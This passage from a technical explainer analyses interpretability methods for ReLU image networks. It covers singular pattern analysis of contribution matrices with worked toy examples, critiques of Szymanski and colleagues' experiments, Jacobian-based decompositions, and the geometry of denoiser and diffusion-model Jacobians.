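### The decomposition of the whole layer

At (2, 1), the contribution matrix of the example network has one row per input and one column per neuron. Its rows are (4.8, −0.4) and (1.2, −1.6).

The columns of U are the *singular patterns*. They have one entry per input component, so for an image network we can display them as images. The matrix H holds the *mixing coefficients*. Its entry hₘₖ, which is always between −1 and 1, says how pattern k enters neuron m. Multiplying it by the singular value σₖ gives the weighted mixing coefficient

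αₘₖ = σₖhₘₖ

and the ICD vector of neuron m is the sum of all the patterns, each multiplied by its α:

ICD vector of neuron m = αₘ₁u₁ + αₘ₂u₂ + …

The number of patterns is at most the number of inputs or the number of neurons, whichever is smaller. The example has two:

| Pattern | Direction u | Singular value σ | α in n₁ | α in n₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.957, 0.290) | 5.01 | 4.94 | −0.85 |
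| 2 | (−0.290, 0.957) | 1.44 | −0.24 | −1.42 |

We can check the first neuron by hand. Pattern 1 contributes 4.94 × (0.957, 0.290) = (4.73, 1.43), and pattern 2 contributes −0.24 × (−0.290, 0.957) = (0.07, −0.23). Their sum is (4.80, 1.20).

Szymanski and colleagues rank the same patterns in two ways. *Broad significance* ranks them by singular value, which gives one order for the whole layer. *Narrow significance* ranks them for a single neuron by the absolute value of α.

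In the example, pattern 1 has the greater broad significance, 5.01 against 1.44. It also has the larger α for n₁ (4.94 against 0.24 in size), but pattern 2 has the larger α for n₂ (1.42 against 0.85). Looking only at the layer's top pattern would therefore miss the pattern that matters most to the ICD vector of n₂.

The two rankings are connected because the square of a singular value is the sum of the squared α values for that pattern across the layer. Here, 5.01² ≈ 4.94² + 0.85². The layer's ranking therefore mostly reflects the neurons with the longest ICD vectors, in this case n₁, whose vector has length 4.95, compared with 1.65 for n₂.

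An ICD vector can be long because the neuron's activity is far from zero or because its weight is concentrated on a few inputs. If a neuron depends on a single input, the length of its ICD vector equals the size of its activity. If it depends equally on d inputs, the length is smaller by a factor of √d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 input components, that factor is 388. So a neuron that responds to one small spot can influence the patterns far more than an equally active neuron that responds to the whole image.

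The patterns do not depend on whether a neuron is active or inactive. Reversing the sign of a column of V reverses the sign of that neuron's mixing coefficients and leaves U and Σ unchanged. If n₂ had an activity of 2 rather than −2, with the same switched weight, the patterns and singular values would be the same. A strongly inactive neuron in a ReLU layer can therefore determine the leading pattern, even though it passes nothing on to the next layer. Szymanski and colleagues also run SPA separately on the active and inactive neurons of a hidden layer to avoid mixing the two.

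### Why the first pattern has only one sign

Both entries of the first pattern in the example are positive. Because the weights are squared, the first pattern of any contribution matrix has only positive entries, apart from possible zeros and a possible sign flip of the whole pattern.

To get the entry of the matrix VVᵀ for inputs j and k, we multiply each neuron's contribution from j by its contribution from k and add up these products over the layer's neurons. Both contributions have the sign of the neuron's activity, so no product is negative, and VVᵀ has no negative entries. In the example, its rows are (23.2, 6.4) and (6.4, 4.0).

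The first pattern is a vector u of length one that maximises uᵀVVᵀu. This quantity is the sum of the products uⱼuₖ, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of VVᵀ. No entry of VVᵀ is negative, so replacing every entry of u by its absolute value makes no term smaller, and it leaves the length of u unchanged. We can therefore choose a first pattern with no negative entries. If the first singular value is strictly larger than the second, this pattern is unique up to flipping all its signs at once. This result is a case of the Perron–Frobenius theorem on non-negative matrices.

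An untrained network with random weights would also produce a single-colour heatmap of the first pattern, so finding one isn't a discovery about the network.

The first pattern is u₁ = Vh₁/σ₁, where h₁ contains the first mixing coefficient of every neuron. When u₁ has no negative entries, each of those coefficients is zero or has the same sign as the neuron's activity. The minus signs then cancel, and u₁ is a weighted sum of the ICD vectors with their signs removed. In the example, it is 0.986 × (4.8, 1.2) plus 0.169 × (0.4, 1.6), all divided by 5.01. Because SPA doesn't subtract the mean of the columns before the SVD, the first pattern is close to an average of where the layer's neurons have their largest squared weights.

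The later patterns must be at right angles to the first, so if every entry of u₁ is positive, each later pattern must have both positive and negative entries. This isn't always true when u₁ contains zeros. For instance, if one neuron depended only on the first input and another only on the second, the patterns would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and neither would have mixed signs.

The two signs in a later pattern can look like excitation and inhibition. Szymanski and colleagues multiply a pattern by the sign of a neuron's α before displaying it for that neuron. For n₂, this turns pattern 2 into (0.290, −0.957), whose signs match those of n₂'s switched weight, (1, −2).

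But this is a coincidence, because the mixed signs come from the requirement that the patterns be at right angles. If the switched weight were (1, 2) and the activity still −2, the ICD vector would be the same (−0.4, −1.6), and so would everything SPA computes from it. The displayed pattern would still have a minus sign on the second input, although that input's weight would now be positive.

### How much a pattern adds to the activity

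A neuron's activity is the sum of the entries of its ICD vector. Since that vector is a sum of patterns, we can add up the entries of each pattern separately:

v = α₁ × (sum of the entries of u₁) + α₂ × (sum of the entries of u₂) + …

In the example, the entries of pattern 1 add up to 1.247 and those of pattern 2 to 0.667. Multiplying by the α values (before rounding) recovers both activities:

| Neuron | From pattern 1 | From pattern 2 | Activity |
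|---|---|---|---|
| n₁ | 6.16 | −0.16 | 6.00 |
| n₂ | −1.06 | −0.94 | −2.00 |

For n₂, pattern 2 has the greater narrow significance, but pattern 1 adds slightly more to the activity. This can happen because both rankings measure how much of the ICD vector's length each pattern accounts for, not how much it adds to the activity. Positive and negative entries both add to the length, but they cancel in the sum.

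A pattern can have high broad significance and still add nothing to any neuron's activity. Suppose two neurons both have an activity of 5, one with the switched weight (7, 1) and the other with (1, 7). Their ICD vectors are (4.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 4.9). The first pattern is (0.71, 0.71) with a singular value of 5, and the second is (0.71, −0.71) with a singular value of 4.8, so their broad significance is nearly equal. But the entries of the second pattern add up to zero, so the activity of both neurons comes entirely from the first pattern.

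The second pattern is still useful because it captures the whole difference between the two neurons, one of which depends almost entirely on the first input and the other on the second. Without it, they would look identical in SPA. But a large singular value doesn't mean that a pattern makes up a large part of the layer's activity.

The entries of the first pattern all have the same sign, so they never cancel in this way. Their sum is between 1 and √d, and it is largest when the pattern spreads evenly over all d inputs. A faint pattern that covers a whole image can therefore add much more to the activities than an intense one confined to a few pixels, even if the faint pattern has a smaller singular value.

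### How the patterns change with the input

Within one linear region, the switched weights stay fixed, and so does the percentage of a neuron's activity that each input receives. For n₁, the split is 80% and 20% at every input in the same region as (2, 1). The activities still vary, and they set the lengths of the columns of V, so the patterns can change even where the network is linear. At (4, 1), which is in the same region, n₁ has an activity of 10 and n₂ has 0. The second column of V is then zero, which leaves a single pattern, (0.970, 0.243).

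Crossing a boundary also changes the percentages abruptly. The input (1, 0) is on the boundary where a₃ switches on. Approaching it from one side gives n₁ the ICD vector (2.4, 0.6), and from the other side (1.08, 1.92). The entries of each vector add up to the neuron's activity of 3.

At (0.2, 0.2), where all three hidden neurons are active, the first pattern is (0.487, 0.873) and the singular values are 3.39 and 0.12. The first pattern has its larger component on the second input here, whereas at (2, 1) it was on the first input.

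### Cost

The gradients usually take the most computation in SPA. Automatic differentiation returns the gradient of one neuron per backward pass, so a layer with 1,000 neurons takes 1,000 passes.

Szymanski and colleagues apply SPA to the output layer of VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 with one output neuron for each of 1,000 classes. The network takes as input the 150,528 numbers of a 224 by 224 colour image, so V is a matrix of about 150,000 by 1,000. At four bytes per number, V takes up roughly 600 megabytes, which fits in an ordinary computer's memory.

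We can also compute the SVD from the much smaller matrix VᵀV, which has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Its eigenvectors are the columns of H, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. Each column h, with its singular value σ, gives a pattern u = Vh/σ. Squaring loses precision in the smallest singular values, but this hardly matters if we only want the top few patterns.

Hidden layers can require far more computation and memory. In a convolutional layer, Szymanski and colleagues count every position of every filter as a separate neuron. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 filters at 14 by 14 positions, or about 100,000 neurons. SPA on that layer would require about 100,000 backward passes and produce a matrix of about 60 gigabytes.

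The computation is much easier for a small network. Szymanski and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, using images cropped to 24 by 24 pixels, which gives 1,728 inputs. Its second convolutional layer has 9,216 neurons, so V has about 16 million entries and fits in 64 megabytes. Because there are more neurons than inputs, the layer has at most 1,728 patterns, and working with VVᵀ takes less computation than working with VᵀV.

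These computational requirements are for a single input. Each new image needs its own gradients and SVD, and the method does not link its patterns to those of the previous image.

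## What singular patterns showed in image classifiers

Szymanski and colleagues tried SPA on VGG16 and on a much smaller image classifier with two convolutional layers, which they call 2CONV. The experiments date from 2019 and early 2020. No one appears to have independently replicated any of them, although several later papers study the same questions with other methods.

### Patterns at the output of VGG16

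The first experiment applied SPA to VGG16's output layer and displayed the patterns as heatmaps. In one example, VGG16 classified an image of baseballs as crayfish. An error like this is a good test for an interpretability method because we want to know which part of the image raised the crayfish score.

The heatmaps can suggest an answer but can't confirm it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a pattern with a large coefficient for the crayfish neuron followed the stitching on the balls. It would be tempting to conclude that the network confused stitching with legs. To test this, a researcher would have to paint over the stitching and see whether the crayfish score fell. Szymanski and colleagues made no such change to the images, so the VGG16 results rest on reading heatmaps by eye. (They did compare heatmaps numerically between trained and untrained networks, but only for 2CONV.)

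SPA also doesn't quite explain why VGG16 classified the image as crayfish rather than baseball. Crayfish had the higher score, so we need to explain the difference between the two scores, but ICD splits each score separately.

Subtracting two classes' ICD vectors can give a different result from applying ICD to the difference between their scores, even in the example network. Suppose n₁ and n₂ are class scores at the input (2, 1), where n₁ leads by 6 − (−2) = 8. Subtracting the ICD vector of n₂ from that of n₁ gives (5.2, 2.8), so the first input seems to account for most of the lead. But the lead is a linear function of the input, x₁ + 3x₂ + 3, and applying ICD to it directly gives (0.8, 7.2), so the second input accounts for 90% of it. Both splits add up to 8, but they differ because ICD squares the weights, and subtracting before squaring gives a different result from subtracting after.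 For a misclassified image, splitting the lead directly seems more relevant.

### How many patterns a layer needs

The second experiment counts how many singular values of the contribution matrix, starting from the largest, it takes to reach 90% of their total for one image and one layer. This doesn't require anyone to read a heatmap. In the example network, the first singular value is 78% of the total at (2, 1), so the count is two. At (0.2, 0.2), the first singular value is 97% of the total, so the count is one.

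Szymanski and colleagues trained 2CONV on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. Random labels are unrelated to the images' content, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. With true labels, the networks reached 99.4% accuracy on MNIST test images and 81% on CIFAR-10 test images. With random labels, they reached 90% on MNIST training images and 99.8% on CIFAR-10 training images. Test accuracy is low with random labels because there is nothing to generalise. The researchers then averaged the count over 100 randomly chosen images and expressed it as a proportion of the layer's singular values.

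In the first layer, the CIFAR-10 networks needed more patterns than the MNIST networks, and each dataset gave the same result with true labels as with random ones. The results changed gradually through the next two layers, and by the fourth and fifth layers, the networks with random labels needed more patterns than those with true labels. The output layer looked about the same in all four networks. Szymanski and colleagues conclude that the first layer's representation reflects only the complexity of the images, while the later layers use more of their capacity when the network has to memorise.

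That is an appealing result, but there are several reasons to be careful with it.

MNIST may need few patterns in the first layer simply because most of each image is black. No switches come before this layer, so each neuron's switched weight is just its filter, and the image can only change the activities. A neuron that receives only black pixels has an activity equal to its bias. If the biases are small, those neurons have short ICD vectors and hardly affect the singular values.

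A higher count also doesn't necessarily mean that the layer detects more things. The earlier pair of neurons with the switched weights (7, 1) and (1, 7) had singular values of 5 and 4.8 when both activities were 5, so the count was two. If the second neuron's activity falls to 0.5 while the weights stay the same, the singular values become 4.90 and 0.49. The first is then 91% of the total, so the count drops to one. The random-label networks might therefore have needed more patterns because their activities were more evenly spread, and the published counts can't rule this out.

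A 90% share of the singular values is also not a 90% share of the activity, although the paper describes it that way. When those two neurons have equal activities, the second pattern adds nothing to either of them.

The output layer has only ten neurons, so the count for each image is a whole number from one to ten. Similar averages in the four networks are therefore weak evidence that they use the layer similarly.

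The paper describes only one network per condition. Averaging over 100 images reduces the noise from the choice of images, but not from the training run. This could matter more for random labels, since *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks that perfectly memorise the same random labels still differ substantially on images they haven't seen. Networks with different predictions may still have similar pattern counts, but a few more training runs would have shown whether they do.

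### Related evidence on memorisation

Other methods locate memorisation in broadly similar places. *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018) examines 60 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, ten for each of several proportions of random labels. The researchers compressed the activations of one layer at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They located memorisation in the final three convolutional layers, or earlier when every label was random. Compressing with PCA was less useful for detecting memorisation, because a few components were enough to recover good accuracy. PCA of recorded activations is not SPA, but this result is a reason not to assume that every SVD-based count will be sensitive to memorisation.

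*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) covers a more modern network, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet photographs with correct labels. The researchers also gave each training image a random label, and trained a small classifier after each block of the transformer to predict it. The classifier after the first block got almost none of the random labels right, but those after later blocks were highly accurate. Information that identifies individual images therefore seems to become easier to read out with depth, even in a network that never had to memorise random labels.

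*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports similar evidence from the weights of three types of network, trained on either true or random labels. The inner layers' weights had a low effective rank with true labels and a much higher one with random labels. This agrees with the 2CONV result for later layers, though it concerns the weights rather than the patterns for an image.

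### Comparing maps across inputs

The 90% count applies to one image at a time. If a layer needs ten patterns for each of 100 images, it could use the same ten every time or a thousand different ones. Szymanski and colleagues note this limitation.

Their later work does compare inputs, but it uses the linear maps directly and leaves out SPA. Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2021), in *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks*, proceed as follows:

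1. Choose N training images and compute the output layer's linear map at each one.
2. Use every map to classify all N images, not just the one it came from.
3. Define the similarity of two maps as the fraction of images to which they assign the same class.
4. Put the similarities in an N by N matrix, find its eigenvalues, and divide each by their sum to get λ₁, λ₂, …

The *conceptual capacity* is the entropy of these numbers:

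K = −(λ₁ log₂ λ₁ + λ₂ log₂ λ₂ + …)

If all the maps classify the images identically, K is zero. Suppose instead that two maps classify two images and agree on only one. The similarity matrix then has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), the λ values are 0.75 and 0.25, and K is 0.81. We can read 2ᴷ as the effective number of different maps, which is about 1.75 here and can never exceed N.

Szymanski and colleagues trained VGG16 and ResNet101, a residual network with about 43 million parameters, until the networks made no errors on the training images. For both architectures and both datasets, the capacity was lower with true labels than with random ones. The much smaller 2CONV showed the same difference.

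In a more gradual test, they trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus up to 5,000 with random labels. Test error and capacity both rose with the number of random labels. The increase in training images could have explained this, so they repeated the experiment with the total fixed at 15,000. The relationship held, although the ResNet101 results were noisy.

The comparison fails between architectures, since ResNet101 generally had a lower capacity than VGG16 but did worse on the test images. Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend the measure mainly for comparing networks of the same design, and concede that it may be fairly crude. They later added a correction for how well the maps for different classes separate.

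Conceptual capacity still doesn't show whether singular patterns recur. It compares the maps' classifications, and maps with very different weights can classify inputs the same way. In the example network, both switched weights of n₁ change sign between the inputs (2, 1) and (0.2, 0.2). But if n₁ and n₂ are class scores, both maps give n₁ the higher score at both inputs, so their similarity is 1 and K is zero.

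### How the switches are set

All of these analyses take the linear map at an input as given, but finding that map is arguably the hard part. Once we know which neurons are active, the rest is matrix multiplication, and the map doesn't show why those neurons were active.

At (2, 1) in the example network, the map for n₁ is 2x₁ + x₂ + 1, which doesn't show that a₃ exists. Yet keeping a₃ off is an important part of what the network does with this input, because both weights would change sign if a₃ were on.

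There is good evidence that switches also matter in trained networks. *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) reports that almost all the information a ReLU network learns is in its switches. *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by splitting each neuron's output into its sign and size, then changing one while holding the other fixed as the network ran. Reversing a random 20% of the signs reduced accuracy to about 10%, which is near chance. When every size was replaced with a random number, a residual network on CIFAR-10 kept an accuracy of 93–95%.

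Several details weaken this contrast. In the second test the researchers restored the correct signs at every layer, whereas errors from the reversed signs could spread and grow. Reversing the sign of a positive ReLU output also gives a negative number, which a ReLU never produces, so some of the damage may come from feeding later layers unfamiliar values. Sizes mattered more without skip connections, and a plain ReLU network lost about 36 percentage points of accuracy when its sizes became random. Still, a residual network classified almost normally with random sizes, which is hard to explain unless the switches carry most of the information.

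### Analysing the inactive neurons

Szymanski and colleagues answer the objection by analysing the inactive neurons too. On average, 48% of VGG16's neurons were inactive for an ImageNet photograph, as were 83% of 2CONV's neurons for an MNIST image and 81% for a CIFAR-10 image.

These percentages probably overstate how many neurons contribute to the output. In 2CONV, max pooling keeps only one of every four convolutional neurons, and the paper's definition counts the other three as inactive. Under that definition, at most 26% of the MNIST network's neurons could be active. But Szymanski and colleagues report 27% for one set of noisy MNIST images, so they apparently counted every neuron with positive activity, whether or not max pooling kept it.

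In the January 2020 version of their paper, Szymanski and colleagues combine the x − c vectors of a layer's inactive neurons and call the result *inactive state sensitivity*, or Insens. For neuron i, the vector is

ωᵢ = x − cᵢ = vᵢŵᵢ/‖ŵᵢ‖²

Because vᵢ is negative, this vector points in the direction that pushes the neuron's activity further below zero. At (2, 1), a₃ has an activity of −2 and the weight (−1, −1), so its vector is (−2/2) × (−1, −1) = (1, 1). Increasing either input would make a₃'s activity more negative, so it would stay off.

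Insens is the weighted sum of these vectors:

Ω = sum of (mᵢ/N)ωᵢ over the inactive neurons

Here N is the number of training inputs and mᵢ is how many of them activate neuron i. If a₃ were active for a quarter of the training inputs, it would add (0.25, 0.25). A neuron that is never active adds nothing, because its switch never changes the map. A neuron that is usually active but is off for this input gets a large weight.

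The length of ωᵢ is the distance to the point where the neuron would switch on if the map at x held that far. So among neurons with the same mᵢ/N, those furthest from switching on contribute the most to the picture. This weighting suits a study of what keeps the network's state stable. But the neurons that only just stayed off, which Insens weights least, are arguably more interesting if we want to know which details of an image decide its map.

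The method also assumes that something in the input turns each inactive neuron off, which need not be true. A neuron with the activity x₁ − 1 is off at the input (0, 0) only because of its bias. Its vector is (−1, 0), which would mean making a black pixel darker.

### The noise test

For a 2CONV network trained on clean MNIST images, the Insens heatmaps highlighted both the strokes of a digit and the dark outline around them. Szymanski and colleagues took this to mean that the network relies on the contrast at the edges of the digit, and that noise elsewhere in the background should do less harm. They tested the prediction on 10,000 images by adding random noise to the background in three ways:

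| Background | Accuracy | Active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 99.4% | 17% |
| Noise except within 3 pixels of the digit | 87% | 27% |
| Noise except in a frame at the image's edge | 45% | 23% |
| Noise everywhere outside the digit | 32% | 25% |

(The paper's appendix gives 86.0% rather than 87% in the second row.)

The frame is a sensible control because it has as many clean pixels as the outline. Keeping the outline clean preserved about twice as much accuracy as keeping the frame clean, so the location of the clean pixels matters. Unlike the VGG16 heatmaps, this test was an intervention, and its result matched the prediction.

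The experiment is weaker evidence that Insens is a good method. Anyone who knows that convolutional networks respond to edges might have predicted that noise next to a digit does more damage than noise in the corners. The experiment also doesn't compare Insens with competing methods. A fairer test would have kept each method's highest-ranked pixels free of noise and compared the resulting accuracies.

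The last column of the table fits poorly with the claim about stability. Insens is supposed to show what keeps the switches in place, yet the share of active neurons rose the most, from 17% to 27%, when the outline was clean. This doesn't refute the claim, because the heatmaps describe only the penultimate layer, which has 512 of the network's 38,144 neurons. That layer could have stayed stable while earlier ones changed, but the accuracy figures alone don't show that it did.

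Szymanski and colleagues also added the active neurons to the sum, and the heatmaps hardly changed. They suggest that the switched weights already account for the active neurons. It may also be because inactive neurons outnumber active ones by about four to one. Either way, the result doesn't show that active and inactive neurons carry different information.

### From inactive state sensitivity to separate patterns

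The February 2020 version of the paper drops Insens and runs SPA separately on the active and inactive neurons of a hidden layer. Szymanski and colleagues show the top three patterns of each group for a few CIFAR-10 images, and say the inactive patterns show fine details of the features and regions the network is sensitive to. They again judged this by eye, and they present the value of the inactive patterns as a hypothesis.

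The change has a drawback that the paper doesn't discuss. The ICD vectors lose the signs of the weights, which the x − c vectors keep. For example, a₃ at (2, 1) and a neuron with the same activity but the weight (1, −1) both have the ICD vector (−1, −1), while their Insens vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, 1). One neuron stays off when the first input increases and the other when it decreases. The point of studying inactive neurons was to learn which change would switch them on, but SPA shows only where they are sensitive.

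Both methods also analyze one input at a time, which limits what they can find. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons that respond to the absence of something. Such a neuron might receive a positive input from a detector for setter-like fur and a negative one from a detector for a spaniel's snout. In a photograph of an Irish setter, the missing spaniel snout helps raise the neuron's activity, but there are no snout pixels to highlight.

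To address this, they compute the attribution for the setter class on photographs of other dogs, where the snout is present and its pixels contribute negatively. They checked this on a small hand-built network that detects rightward motion and is inhibited by leftward motion. Attribution on other inputs revealed the inhibition, which standard attribution had missed.

ICD couldn't take advantage of this remedy as it stands, because the snout's contribution to a positive setter score could never be negative.

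## Factorising the linear map itself

SPA squares the switched weights, so its patterns can't show whether an input raises or lowers a neuron's activity. A simpler method skips the contributions and takes the SVD of the Jacobian J, whose rows are the switched weights themselves:

J = σ₁u₁h₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂h₂ᵀ + …

Each right singular vector h is an input pattern. Adding a little of h to the input changes the layer's activities along the matching left singular vector u. The singular value σ is the gain, the length of the change in activities divided by the length of the change in input.

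### What the Jacobian measures

J describes which changes in the input the layer would respond to, while the contribution matrix weights each neuron by its present activity, so the two can give opposite rankings of patterns. Suppose one neuron has the switched weight (10, 0) and an activity of 0.1, and another has the switched weight (0, 1) and an activity of 5. The top pattern of J is the first input, with a gain of 10, compared with 1 for the second. The ICD vectors are (0.1, 0) and (0, 5), so the top pattern of SPA is the second input.

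In the example network at (2, 1), the rows of J are (2, 1) and (1, −2). They have the same length and are at right angles, so a step of length one in any direction changes the activities by 2.236. Both singular values therefore equal 2.236, and any two perpendicular directions can serve as the patterns. SPA gives a definite pair at this input, (0.957, 0.290) and (−0.290, 0.957), only because it squares the weights and multiplies by the activities.

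At (0.2, 0.2), where the Jacobian's rows are (−3, −4) and (−2, −5), the singular values are 7.29 and 0.96. The first pattern is (0.48, 0.88), almost the same as SPA's. SPA gives the pattern a positive coefficient for n₁ because n₁ has positive activity, but the Jacobian shows that moving the input along the pattern lowers n₁.

Adding a constant to every class score changes SPA's patterns but not J. However, adding the same linear function to every score does change J, even though the probabilities stay the same. Subtracting the average row from every row of J removes this effect. If n₁ and n₂ are class scores at (2, 1), the rows become (0.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −1.5). The tie disappears and a single pattern remains, (0.32, 0.95). This is the direction of x₁ + 3x₂, the part of n₁ − n₂ that depends on the input.

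### Finding the patterns without building the matrix

Navarrete Michelini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *A Tour of Convolutional Networks Guided by Linear Interpreters*, compute the top patterns without ever writing down the matrix. They run the network on an image, freeze its switches, and pass other inputs through the frozen network. Their algorithm is a version of the power method:

1. Start with a random input pattern h.
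2. Pass h through the frozen network and subtract the output for a blank input, which leaves Jh.
3. Send the result backwards with automatic differentiation, which gives JᵀJh.
4. Scale this to length one, use it as the new h, and repeat.

Each round multiplies the component of h along a singular vector by that vector's squared singular value, so the component with the largest singular value comes to dominate. Subtracting the first term of the SVD from the map and running the algorithm again gives the second pattern.

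This can require far less computation than SPA. Each round takes one forward and one backward pass, however many neurons the layer has. SPA squares the weights one by one, so it needs a separate gradient for every neuron. Freezing the network during the run also avoids storing its switches, which would take an estimated 4,147 gigabytes for EDSR, a large network that enlarges images.

For ReLU and max pooling, the frozen map is the Jacobian. For some other components it isn't. Instance normalisation, for example, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both computed from the image. Navarrete Michelini and colleagues hold these two numbers fixed, while the true derivative also includes their changes. (The detached Jacobian for language models uses the same idea.)

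### Enlarging images and classifying them

The researchers applied the method to EDSR, a network that makes an image four times larger in each direction. In a classical linear upscaler, the patterns are waves that cover the whole image. EDSR's input patterns were rapid, wave-like oscillations, and the matching outputs were recognisable pieces of the picture, such as an eye or a nose. Outputs with high gains were smooth and confined to small areas, while those with lower gains spread further and had finer detail.

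This example shows why we need both sets of singular vectors. The input pattern alone looks like a patch of stripes, and we can tell only from the output that it affects an eye.

Navarrete Michelini and colleagues also compared EDSR with a simple four-layer network on a picture of a zebra. EDSR's output patterns followed visible parts of the animal, while a pattern from the simpler network in the same area showed no clear features. They conclude that better models capture higher-level objects, but comparing two networks by eye is weak evidence for such a general claim.

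Classifiers are harder to decompose this way. Averaged over 100 ImageNet photographs, the switched bias supplied between 78.5% (AlexNet) and 95.0% (DenseNet-161) of the top score in the six networks tested. The linear part, which is all that an SVD of J can break down, therefore made up at most about a fifth of the score on average.

They say the bias's share rises in networks with better benchmark results, but their numbers don't fit this very well. ResNet-152's share was 81.1%, lower than the 85.5% for VGG-19, which is older and less accurate.

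The share also depends on which image counts as zero. If we add a constant c to every input and adjust the first layer to compensate, the network computes the same function, but an amount Jc moves between the linear part and the bias. Classifiers usually receive pixels with an average colour subtracted, so "zero" is roughly a plain grey image, and a different choice could give different percentages. J itself stays the same, and it still gives the exact response to small changes in the image even when the linear part makes up little of the total score.

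### Denoisers without biases

A bias-free denoiser avoids this problem because its output is exactly J times the noisy image. Mohan and colleagues computed the full SVD of the Jacobian J, a 1,600 by 1,600 matrix, for each of ten natural images of 40 by 40 pixels. The added noise had a standard deviation of 50, on a scale where pixel values run to 255.

Most of the singular values were close to zero, so the network discarded most directions in the noisy image. For the rest, the left and right singular vectors were nearly the same. These vectors showed features of the clean image, while those with negligible singular values looked like unstructured noise. In effect, the network projects the noisy image onto a small set of patterns that vary with the image.

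To count these patterns, they add up the squared singular values:

d = σ₁² + σ₂² + …

They call d the effective dimensionality. If every singular value were 0 or 1, d would equal the number of patterns kept. The stable rank is d divided by the largest squared singular value, so halving every singular value would divide d by four but leave the stable rank unchanged.

The value of d fell roughly in inverse proportion to the image's noise level. The patterns kept at high noise lay almost entirely within the set kept at low noise, with more than 95% overlap. This makes sense because heavy noise hides fine details first. For noise levels from 10 to 100, the clean image lay almost completely within the patterns kept.

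If the network passes the clean image unchanged, the remaining error is the noise that gets through. At noise level s, this noise has an expected squared length of about s²d. Since d is roughly proportional to 1/s, the squared error should be proportional to s, so doubling the noise should double the squared error. If the network projected onto a fixed set of patterns instead, doubling the noise would quadruple the squared error.

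The calculation treats J as fixed while averaging over the noise, although J depends on the noisy image. The measured performance agreed with the prediction anyway, even for networks trained only on weak noise.

### Why input and output patterns coincide

A classifier's input patterns are images and its output patterns are lists of class scores, so the two can't be the same. A denoiser's inputs and outputs are both images, but that alone doesn't make its input and output patterns the same. For example, enlarging an image and then cropping it also produces an image, but each output would be a stretched version of the input.

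Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, give the reason. They consider the best possible denoiser under squared error, for noise that is Gaussian and independent from pixel to pixel. Given a noisy image y, it returns the average of all clean images x that could have produced y, weighted by probability. A classical identity relates this average to the probability density p of noisy images:

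f(y) = y + s² × gradient of log p(y)

(*Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* still uses this identity in 2026.) Differentiating once more gives the Jacobian:

J = Cov(x given y)/s²

The covariance matrix on the right describes the remaining uncertainty about the clean image. Covariance is symmetric, since pixel 1 varies with pixel 2 exactly as much as pixel 2 varies with pixel 1. The noisy value of pixel 1 therefore affects the cleaned value of pixel 2 as much as the noisy value of pixel 2 affects the cleaned value of pixel 1.

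A covariance matrix also has no negative eigenvalues. When a symmetric matrix has this property, its eigenvectors can serve as both the left and right singular vectors, and its singular values are its eigenvalues. So the input and output patterns coincide exactly in the best denoiser, and approximately in a trained network close to it.

We can work this out for an image with two pixels whose values follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. The variance is 9 along the direction (1, 1), where the pixels change together, and 0.25 along (1, −1), where they change in opposite directions. The noise has variance 1 in every direction.

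The best denoiser multiplies each component by its signal variance divided by its total variance. That gives 9/10 = 0.9 for the shared component and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 for the difference. The denoiser's Jacobian is symmetric, with rows (0.55, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.55), so each cleaned pixel is 0.55 times its own noisy value plus 0.35 times its neighbour's.

In this example, d is 0.81 + 0.04 = 0.85, which includes only the noise that gets through. The denoiser also removes some real signal, which adds 0.25 to the squared error and brings the total to 1.1, the sum of the singular values (0.9 + 0.2). Kadkhodaie and colleagues prove in general that the best denoiser's squared error is s² times the average sum of the eigenvalues. A denoiser can therefore have a low error only if most of its gains are small.

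### The patterns inside diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and denoising it in many steps, so the same analysis applies to them. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained bias-free denoisers with 7.6 million parameters on 100,000 face photographs reduced to 80 by 80 pixels.

The patterns for a noisy face were waves that followed its shape. Some ran along contours, and others filled the smooth areas between them. Patterns with lower gain had finer waves. Such a set of patterns is called a *geometry-adaptive harmonic basis*.

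These patterns don't seem to depend much on which photographs the network was trained on. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces generated nearly identical images when started from the same noise. With 100 or fewer training images, each network reproduced its own training images. The experiment compared generated images, not Jacobians, but two networks that compute almost the same function would probably have similar patterns.

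The best test used images for which we know the right answer. Each showed a disk with a variable position, size and brightness on a background of variable brightness. Position takes two numbers, so five numbers describe the whole image. When the noise is weak, the best denoiser should keep exactly five patterns, one for each independent way the image can change.

After the network was trained on 100,000 disk images, its first five patterns closely matched the correct ones. But it also kept extra patterns, which were waves along the disk's edge and across the background that don't appear in any disk image. The number of extra patterns grew as the noise weakened, and the network performed worse than the best possible denoiser.

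This result supports the method, since the top patterns recovered the structure of the data. But a pattern with a clearly non-zero gain may reflect the network's built-in biases rather than anything in the images. Without already knowing the answer, nobody could have used the singular values alone to tell the five correct patterns from the extra ones.

Another experiment shuffled the pixels of every face in the same random way. The shuffled images contained exactly as much information as the originals, but wave-like patterns no longer suited them, and the network denoised them much worse. This is further evidence that the bias towards waves comes from the network.

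*On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) applies the procedure to transformers as well as convolutional networks. The networks in this study predict the noise rather than the clean image. Subtracting the predicted noise, suitably scaled, from the noisy image gives the clean image, so a noise predictor suppresses the directions that a denoiser keeps. The eigenvectors are the same, but their order is reversed, and those with the largest eigenvalues show what the network treats as noise.

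### Stacking the maps of many inputs

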